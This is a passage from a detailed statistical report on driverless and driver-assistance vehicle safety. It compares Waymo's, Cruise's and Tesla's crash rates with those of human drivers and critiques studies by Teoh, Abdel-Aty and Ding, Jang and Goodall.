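Geography matters at least as much. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars, which stayed roughly within the city of San Francisco, with human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay. Chen and colleagues put the human rate of police-reported crashes at 5.86 per million miles in the city, compared with Teoh and colleagues' 2.40 for the wider area. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than the city's human rate, instead of 35% lower than the wider area's.

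The same factors explain most of the difference between the two human injury rates, 1.27 and 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises 1.27 to 1.87, and reweighting towards busy districts raises that to 2.58. The remaining gap, between 2.58 and 6.71, is a factor of 2.6. Most of it is probably due to the difference between the city and its surroundings, since the two police-reported rates differ by a similar factor of 2.4.

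The official mileage may also be wrong. It rose by 29% in the San Francisco urban area in 2024 while recorded crashes fell by 4%, which cut the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. If people didn't drive that much more, the true human rate was higher, and Waymo compared better with human drivers than the study found.

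The city's drivers are the fairer benchmark for cars that stayed in the city, so the 35% estimate is probably too low. Waymo's 90% estimate depends on two corrections, but without them its San Francisco ratio would still be about 0.20. Both sets of data are consistent with a reduction in injury crashes of between 75% and 90%.

### Day and night

Waymo's main comparison with human drivers does not adjust for time of day. According to Waymo, its cars drive a share of their miles overnight that is four times the share for human drivers. Another Waymo study, by Scanlon and colleagues, compared 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 with human driving in the same places, on the same days and at the same hours.

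Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82% lower than that of matched human drivers (95% range 77% to 88%), and its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 90% lower (78% to 100%). Its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than the human drivers would have had, and 189 of those avoided crashes (53%) would have happened between 8 pm and 3:59 am.

The number of crashes a robotaxi prevents depends partly on when people use it. Driverless cars would prevent fewer crashes per mile on morning commutes than in late-night taxi service, even if the ratio of their crash rate to that of human drivers were the same at both times.

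Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes was clearly lower than human drivers' between midnight and 3:59 am, and between 8 pm and midnight on weekdays. The other periods had too few such crashes to tell whether the rates differed.

Time of day may still make a difference, even though the result is 82% in both the time-matched study and the main comparison. If 359 crashes are 82% of the expected number, the human benchmark in the time-matched study was about 3.4 injury crashes per million miles. Matching by hour should have raised the benchmark, but this is lower than the 3.77 in the main comparison. The two analyses probably count or correct injury crashes differently.

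### Insurance claims

Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare liability claims, which other people file for damage or injuries they say the insured vehicle caused. These claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and someone with a wrecked car has a strong reason to file one.

The first study, by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims per mile than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

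Liability claims also depend on who was at fault. If most of a robotaxi's collisions happen because other drivers run into it, its record will look better when measured by claims than by crashes. That may be one reason these reductions are larger than the institute's 68%.

The human benchmark also matches location less precisely than the one for police-reported crashes. In the first study, it was based on the postcodes where policyholders lived, weighted by where Waymo drove, but people also crash away from home. The study did not adjust for road type either, so any freeway driving in the human data would tend to lower the benchmark and make Waymo look worse by comparison. Waymo staff took part in both studies, so the claims are a useful second measure but not an independent one.

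### How many miles a verdict on fatal crashes needs

Even the 271 million miles that Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026 may be too few to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. In the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes.

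Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but includes them in its count of serious-injury crashes. That count is three, so at most three were fatal. Waymo leaves a crash out until it has the police report, so a recent death might not appear yet.

Three crashes where six were expected could be luck, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive before luck became an unlikely explanation, meaning here that a fleet with the human crash rate would do as well less than 2.5% of the time.

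| Fatal crashes on record | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 167 million |
| 1 | 253 million |
| 2 | 328 million |
| 3 | 398 million |

Waymo has passed the first two thresholds but not the last two, and it says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million in six months. At that pace it would reach 398 million early in 2027, though any further fatal crash would raise that threshold again.

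Waymo can reach these thresholds only because its advantage in other crashes is so large. A fleet with a fatal crash rate only 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive roughly 4.4 billion miles for an even chance of proving the difference. A small company with a modest advantage may never be able to show from its own record that it saves lives.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's researchers wrote most of these studies, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. But the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires, and Waymo publishes the identifying number of each crash it includes, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted. After two readers contacted the company in 2024, it revised its method. Among other changes, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its record. Its researchers have also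 put the method through peer review, including for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

The mileage is harder to check because it comes only from Waymo, and the institute had to use Waymo's figures too. However, given the institute's ratio of 0.32, the fleet would be no safer than human drivers only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claimed.

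Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside, which biases the comparison in their favor because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 cars carrying passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, an increase of 39%. The same increase would raise Waymo's own ratio from 0.18 to 0.25, which is still a reduction of 75%.

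Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is also 82% below the human benchmark, which is strong evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

Empty cars create a second problem because they add traffic on their way to collect passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that these extra miles could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo answers that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to reverse it, but this understates the company's case. At a ratio of 0.18, robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. This calculation changes if passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, since their trips may not replace any human-driven miles.

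The human benchmark includes impaired and distracted drivers. Goodall estimates that careful drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. A rough correction based on that estimate raises Waymo's ratio from 0.18 to 0.27 and the institute's from 0.32 to 0.48. On either measure, Waymo still crashes less than half as often as a careful human.

That correction is probably too small at night. A larger share of drivers have been drinking at 2 am than at noon, so a sober person's crash rate may be much further below the average at that hour. A sober taxi driver would also have avoided some of the 189 night-time crashes that Waymo avoided.

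Finally, Waymo keeps changing its software, so a total that goes back years might not reflect how safe its current cars are. So far the results have been stable. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at the end of 2025, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the same figure for March, and the figure was unchanged in June. Subtracting the December totals from the June ones gives a rough count of 64 injury crashes over the last 100 million miles, or 0.6 per million miles, slightly below the earlier rate of 0.7. The total number of crashes with serious or fatal injuries stayed at three, whereas human drivers would have added about 20 over the same distance, though some police reports may still be missing.

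Cumulative totals can be slow to reveal a new safety problem, however. If a bad update doubled the injury-crash rate for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183 and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Detecting the problem from public figures would require results for each software version.

### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese fleets

Other companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

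Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, while operating without a driver. Of these, 32 happened in San Francisco, and 38 happened in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

With 32 crashes, Cruise would have matched the human crash rate for the wider San Francisco area (2.40 per million miles) if it had driven 13.3 million miles in the city. Matching the city's own rate (5.86) would have taken 5.5 million miles, or 4 million with the reweighting Chen and colleagues used for Waymo (8.08).

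Without mileage data, researchers can compare only the crashes themselves. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been more serious on average, but a company can also have a high percentage because it has very few minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues also thought the automated car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes (nine crashes) and 16% of Waymo's (ten crashes). These numbers are far too small to rank the companies.

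Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 possibly police-reportable crashes in the same data, but the researchers classed none of them as driverless. The crashes involved its test cars, so they are not evidence of how its robotaxis drive without a human on board.

The institute's data end before Tesla's robotaxi service began. Tesla was still using safety drivers in August 2026, so calculating its driverless crash rate would require separate counts of crashes and miles with nobody supervising from inside the car.

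Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis in China. The US reporting order doesn't apply there, so NHTSA's database doesn't include their crashes in China. The mileage a company announces isn't enough to calculate a crash rate without a list of crashes over the same miles. This lack of data doesn't mean that these fleets are more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers, but Waymo's results are not evidence that they are safe.

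Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will soon become impractical as fleets grow. Until the rules change, the main alternative is to compare the mix of crash types, as in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers every company that reports to NHTSA. This method doesn't require mileage data. It can show which kinds of crash are unusually common among automated cars' crashes, but not how often a company's cars crash.

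## Crash types: intersections, turns, rear-end collisions, pedestrians and low light

Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the reduction varies from 48% to 97% between types of crash. For each type, Waymo compares the injury crashes its cars had through June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles:

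| Type of crash | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

A secondary crash follows from an earlier collision, such as when one car knocks another into a third. The rows add up to slightly less than the totals of 1,024 and 183, probably because head-on crashes are missing. Waymo lists head-on crashes only among crashes that set off an airbag. It had 9 of these against an expected 13, a difference too small to mean much.

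Intersections account for nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, while human drivers would have had 54. This is the least surprising result, since people often leave the road because they are drunk, asleep or going too fast.

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end collisions per mile as human drivers do. Someone reading a list of Waymo's crashes could easily conclude that its cars are bad at avoiding this type, because rear-end collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers.

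### Crashes that other drivers start

These figures include every vehicle in a crash, even those whose drivers did nothing wrong. In a typical two-car collision, one driver makes a mistake and the other has to react. So a driver who never caused a crash, but was only average at avoiding crashes caused by others, would still have about half the usual number.

At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes, while half the number expected of human drivers would be 202. Waymo's cars must be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers start, for example by running a red light, as well as starting few themselves. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software also avoided most of the intersection crashes that other drivers started, but none of the rear-end crashes they started.

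Teoh and colleagues, whose count for the insurance institute runs to the end of 2024, also sorted Waymo's police-reportable crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14–1.38 |
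| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The first two rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.

Teoh and colleagues found 61% fewer side-impact and angled crashes, a much smaller reduction than the 96% in Waymo's intersection figure. Newer software doesn't explain the gap, because Kusano and colleagues had already found 96% fewer intersection injury crashes in data that end only a month later than Teoh's. The two studies use different human benchmarks, and Teoh and colleagues counted these crashes wherever they happened, including many that hurt nobody. Waymo's cars may be better at avoiding violent intersection crashes than minor angled ones.

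### Why being hit from behind falls least

The same halving gives a very different result for rear-end crashes. Half of the expected 169 is about 85, and Waymo had 88. Waymo's whole advantage in these crashes could come from rarely hitting the car in front, with no improvement in how often other drivers hit it. The halving is rough because pile-ups don't divide neatly into one car that hits and one that gets hit.

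Teoh and colleagues could separate rear-end collisions in which a car hit the one ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often than human-driven cars, and the uncertainty range for that figure just includes zero.

A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit by a driver behind who is looking at a phone. The driver behind also chooses the following distance. The car in front controls only how suddenly it slows down and where it stops, so even a car with perfect software would sometimes be hit from behind.

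Rear-end crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle show a similar reduction of 41% (34 against an expected 57). Empty robotaxis don't distort this measure.

Airbag data also fit a pattern of other vehicles running into Waymo's. Front airbags go off when the front of a car hits something with force. An airbag went off in at least one vehicle in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, but Waymo's own airbags went off in only about 13, where human drivers would have had roughly 280 such crashes.

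*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers crashes of early test cars reported from September 2014 to March 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of an automated one, which happened at twice the frequency found for conventional cars. Most impacts were gentle, with a speed difference below 10 mph in 60% of cases. The reports included contacts too minor for most people to report, so they don't show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

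### Pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo had only seven pedestrian injury crashes, so chance could have slightly affected the estimated reduction. Allowing for chance in that count, the reduction is between about 84% and 96%.

The evidence on cyclists is weaker than either published figure suggests. Teoh and colleagues' ratio of 1.19 is based on three crashes, compared with an estimated 2.5 for human drivers. With one fewer crash, the ratio would have been 0.79.

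The choice of human benchmark also has an unusually large effect here. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, almost five times Teoh and colleagues' rate of 0.05 for police-reported crashes with cyclists. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and for busy districts, which are also likely to have more bicycles.

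| Human benchmark | Fewer pedestrian crashes | Fewer cyclist crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 93% | 86% |
| Teoh and colleagues' | 69% | 34% |

The second row applies the lower benchmark to the same seven and nine Waymo crashes. This benchmark is probably too harsh on Waymo, because it leaves out both corrections. The pedestrian benefit is large on either benchmark, but the cyclist benefit could be anything from modest to very large.

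Automated cars usually aren't the striking vehicle in collisions with people outside cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 20 police-reportable crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or scooter riders across all companies, including supervised test drives. The automated car was the striking vehicle in three. In the others, the person ran or rode into the car, or another vehicle was involved.

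### Comparing the mix of crashes without mileage

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, from November 2026, looks beyond Waymo by comparing the shares of different crash types among automated and human crashes. A type's share depends on its own rate and on the rate of everything else:

ratio of shares = rate ratio for that type ÷ rate ratio for all crashes

The ratio of shares is 0.037 ÷ 0.179 = 0.21 for Waymo's intersection injury crashes and 0.521 ÷ 0.179 = 2.9 for its rear-end crashes. A ratio above 1 therefore means that automated cars improve on human drivers by less in that type of crash than they do elsewhere, not that they have more of those crashes per mile.

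Jang assembled 2,450 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021. The comparison with human driving uses the 828 from 2021 to 2024, because a national sample of police-reported human crashes is available for those years. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to assign each crash to a federal category based on the company's description. Jang tried several definitions of a crash serious enough to count, and claimed a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

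Two differences passed the test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Both results agree with Waymo's crash rates by type.

The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two. The language model matched the federal data on crash type only 74% of the time, but it tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would strengthen that finding. The federal data can't confirm its labels for turns across a path. Jang also counted every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn, which needs no language model. These crashes still made up a smaller share of automated-car crashes than of human ones (0.57 to 0.76 times the human share), but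 a larger share (1.24 times) after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

The study is open to crashes from any company, but Waymo accounts for 455 of its 576 driverless crashes and Cruise for nearly all the rest.

Counting tows in the federal data can mislead. When Jang counted every crash that ended with a tow, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. But companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes were left.

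Jang's data also support the idea that automated cars react to other drivers' mistakes. When vehicles travelling on different roads collided while crossing an intersection, the automated car had already stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Some of these cars had probably stopped for the hazard and were hit anyway, but others may have been waiting or in the way.

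### Quasi-induced exposure

Jang also estimates how often automated cars hit the vehicle ahead, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that the struck car in a rear-end crash is more or less a random car that happened to be in front. The number of times a group of cars gets hit from behind then indicates how much that group drives, and can stand in for mileage:

ratio = times the group hits a vehicle ahead ÷ times another vehicle hits it from behind

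For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% range 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the range was 0 to 0.45.

The method is misleading if a group gets hit unusually often for the distance it drives. If robotaxis get hit more because they brake abruptly, the ratio is too low and makes them look safer than they are. Jang sees no sign of this, since 52% of automated cars were stationary when struck, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes too hard is usually still moving when the car behind hits it.

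Mileage provides a better check. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in which a Waymo car hit the car ahead and 13 in which another vehicle hit it from behind, a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. But their direct per-mile comparison gave 0.09. Other drivers seem to hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit each other, so the ratio method probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

### Abdel-Aty and Ding on dawn, dusk and turns

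The widely reported study *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that the odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones at dawn or dusk, and 1.99 times as high in turns. Most of its other results favoured automation, including odds ratios of 0.34 for rain and 0.46 for rear-end crashes.

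The study covers 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles and 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation, mostly from 2016 to 2022. Of the 2,100, 1,099 involved Level 4 vehicles, many of them test cars, and 1,001 involved ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems and a human in charge. These two groups are so different that averages over all 2,100 crashes describe neither well. For example, it was raining in 11% of the 2,100 crashes but in only 3% of the Level 4 crashes used in the study's main comparison.

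That comparison leaves out driver assistance, so the two headline figures come from only 548 of the 2,100 crashes, all involving Level 4 vehicles in California. The researchers matched each one with five human crashes on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. The human crashes came from the same place or, if there weren't enough, from similar places within five miles. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for features that distinguished the automated crash in each group from the other five.

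### What odds ratios from crashes alone can show

Medical researchers use this matched case-control design to study causes of disease. For example, they might compare smoking rates among lung cancer patients and similar people without cancer. The healthy group shows how common smoking is, so the odds ratio is a good guide to how much smoking raises the risk.

In Abdel-Aty and Ding's study, everyone has the disease. The "cases" are automated crashes and the "controls" are human crashes, with no sample of uneventful driving by either. The odds ratio can therefore show that dusk is more common among automated crashes than among human ones, but not that automated cars crash more often at dusk than humans do. An example with invented numbers shows the difference:

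| | Dawn and dusk | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by humans | 10 million | 190 million |
| Miles driven by the fleet | 10 million | 190 million |
| Human crashes | 40 | 760 |
| Fleet crashes | 20 | 76 |
| Rate ratio | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The odds ratio for dawn and dusk is (20 ÷ 76) ÷ (40 ÷ 760) = 5, yet the fleet crashes half as often as humans at those hours. A fleet that did an unusually large share of its driving at dusk could also have a high odds ratio without driving any worse then.

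Matching on time of day helps with the second problem but creates another. At 6 pm in San Francisco, it is dusk in early March, dark in December and bright in June. Among crashes at the same hour, the light therefore depends mostly on the time of year, which the researchers didn't match. If a company tested more in some months than in others, that difference could look like an effect of the light.

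### Problems in the data

The dawn and dusk result rests on about 14 automated crashes. The supplementary tables of Abdel-Aty and Ding also give the share of crashes with each feature, from which one can calculate simple odds ratios without the model:

| Feature | Automated crashes | Human crashes | Simple odds ratio | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
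| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Rear-end | 48.2% | 45.3% | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 0.27 |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

Before modelling, dawn and dusk were about half as common among automated crashes as among human ones, and turning was equally common. The modelled odds would normally differ somewhat from these raw figures, because the human column covers all human crashes, not just the matched ones, and the model adjusts for several features at once. But matching on the hour should make the light in the two groups more alike, so it is hard to see how it could turn half the odds into five times the odds.

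One of the published 95% ranges, 0.057 to 0.164 around an odds ratio of 0.097, is too narrow to be consistent with the supplement. The supplement lists 0.18% of the 548 automated crashes as fatal, which is one crash. An odds ratio that depends on a single crash should have a range extending at least sevenfold in each direction, but this one extends less than twofold. Either the table or the model contains an error, so the ranges for dawn, dusk and turning should also be trusted less.

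Some of the crashes counted as "automated" happened while a person was driving. In the wider data, Level 4 vehicles rear-ended human-driven vehicles 67 times, and the test driver had control in 72% of those crashes. The paper doesn't mention removing such crashes from the matched comparison. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid also criticized the study for not describing the systems in detail.

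Human-driven vehicles hit the Level 4 vehicles from behind 252 times, with software driving the Level 4 vehicle in 64% of those cases and test drivers in the rest. The quasi-induced exposure ratio, which divides the number of times a vehicle hit another from behind by the number of times it was hit, is then about 19 ÷ 161 = 0.12 for the software and 48 ÷ 91 = 0.53 for the test drivers. The software's ratio is almost the same as Jang's. The test drivers' ratio was over four times as high in similar vehicles, though they may have been driving on different roads.

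### Whether the turning result still holds

Newer data make it very unlikely that turns are more dangerous for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes of all kinds at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. Even if Waymo's car was turning in all 15, human drivers would do better only if they were turning in fewer than 15 of their 404, or under 4%. Turning is much more common than that in human crashes, accounting for 10.5% of all those in Abdel-Aty and Ding's data.

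Automated cars could still have a smaller weakness when turning. A car that hesitates during a turn may get hit from behind, as Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, and Waymo would count that as a rear-end crash. Jang's result doesn't settle this either, because a turn across another vehicle's path counts the same way whether the automated car or the other driver was turning.

Crashes per million turns would show whether Waymo's cars turn more safely than human drivers, if counted separately for left and right turns and for turns with and without a green arrow. Waymo could count its own turns from its driving logs. GPS traces could provide an estimate for human drivers, and the crash reports would have to record which vehicle was turning. Even if Waymo's cars did better than people, other companies' cars could still do worse, since the test cars in Abdel-Aty and Ding's study came from several developers.

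### Whether the dawn and dusk result still holds

No newer study directly tests automated driving at dawn and dusk. Teoh and colleagues had lighting data but grouped dawn and dusk with daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo does a much larger share of its driving overnight, so the difference isn't a sign that it drives poorly at night.

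Waymo's comparison by time of day can't settle the question either. Twilight lasts only about half an hour at each end of the day, so even a sharp rise in risk could disappear in an average over several hours. A weakness at dusk is also plausible because a low sun affects cameras.

There isn't much reason to believe the fivefold figure, given the 14 crashes, the unexplained reversal and the age of the test cars. Even if it were correct and applied to Waymo today, the company's injury-crash rate at dawn and dusk would be about 5.25 × 0.18 = 0.95 times the human rate. The study therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers at dusk.

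Waymo probably already has enough data to test the fivefold figure. If 5% of its miles were in twilight, that would be about 13.6 million miles, over which average human drivers would have around 51 injury crashes. Waymo would have about 9 if it did as well as usual and about 48 if the fivefold figure were right, a difference far too large for chance to obscure. The company knows when and where its cars drove each mile, so it could use the height of the sun to identify the miles driven in twilight. For human drivers, researchers could combine crash times with traffic counts for each hour and date. The weeks around the clock changes would be especially useful, because the light at a given hour changes suddenly while people's routines stay much the same.

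## Systems that rely on a human driver: highways, traffic jams and city streets

Most of the evidence on automated highway driving is about a person and a system working together. Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, reports that in the first ten months of 2025 the company's customers in North America drove 1.2 billion highway miles with Full Self-Driving switched on, counting only cars with its fourth-generation computer. That is more than four times the distance Waymo's driverless fleet had covered on all roads by June 2026. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise.

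### Two drivers, one crash rate

The crashes that such a system causes depend on both partners:

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes by the system per mile × share that the human fails to correct

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes 4 mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and the driver corrects 95% of them. Together they have 0.2 crashes per million miles, while the software alone would have 4. If an update halves the mistakes but the driver, trusting the system more, corrects only 85% of them, the crash rate rises to 0.3 (2 × 0.15), even though the software has improved.

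Sometimes the human driver makes the mistake. After a Tesla crashed into a woman's home in June 2026 and killed her, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

### Goodall's correction for freeway driving

Drivers also choose where to switch the system on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much this choice made Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, look safer. Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than in Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reports counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed.

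Tesla didn't separate freeways from other roads, so Goodall took the missing numbers from two studies that had recorded people driving. One followed 28 cars, mostly Teslas. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. The other study recorded 3,500 Americans in their own cars. They did 28% of their driving on freeways, and had 2.01 times as many police-reportable or severe crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

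Goodall then asked what the crash rates would have been if both groups of Tesla miles had included 28% freeway driving. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its crash rate on freeways, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9, so f = 22.3

adjusted rate = 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3 = 38.5

The manual rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had about the right mix. Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot does worse than manual driving.

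The 10% is itself fragile, because it depends on the figure of 2.01. Repeating the calculation with other plausible ratios gives very different answers:

| Crash rate on other roads ÷ freeway rate | Where the ratio comes from | Autopilot compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes in the study of 3,500 drivers | 47% fewer crashes |
| 2.01 | Police-reportable and severe crashes in the same study | 10% fewer |
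| 3.5 | Airbag and other restraint crashes in manually driven Teslas, 2025 | About a third more |

The first ratio is based on only about nine crashes. The third uses data from Tesla's own cars and a similar definition of a crash, but it covers later years and defines highways more strictly. Goodall's correction shows that the road mix could explain most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but it can't show whether Autopilot made driving slightly safer or slightly more dangerous.

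Goodall also adjusted for age. People under 25 hold 12% of US driving licences but make up only 0.7% of Tesla owners, and they crash about twice as often as the average driver. If Tesla's drivers had the same age distribution as US drivers, the company's reported crash rates would be about 11% higher. The adjustment applies equally to Autopilot and manual driving, so it affects Tesla's comparison of its customers with the general public but not the comparison between the two modes.

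### Tesla's newer figures by type of road

Tesla now publishes some of the data that Goodall lacked. In its file for European regulators, Tesla defines a "major collision" as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. It counts the collision against Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. The manual rates are for Teslas with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features.

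| Type of road | Supervised miles | Major collisions, supervised | Per million miles, supervised | Per million miles, manual | Rate ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Arterials | 201 million | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.22–0.45 |
| Busy town streets | 423 million | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.59 |
| Local access roads | 82 million | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.79 |
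| All | 1,912 million | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 | – |

In the bottom row, supervised driving looks 61% safer than manual driving, but 63% of the supervised miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, drivers would have had about 752 major collisions over the supervised miles. They actually had 382, which is 49% fewer. Correcting for the road mix therefore reduces the apparent safety advantage much less than it did for Autopilot.

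Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's cut-off leaves out some crashes that the system helped to cause, because drivers can need more than five seconds to respond to a sudden danger. He also knows of several fatal crashes in which the impact destroyed the equipment that would have sent Tesla the data. But Tesla would have to have missed about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as it counted, for the whole difference to disappear. Missing a handful of the worst crashes could still distort a comparison of deaths, which Tesla doesn't publish.

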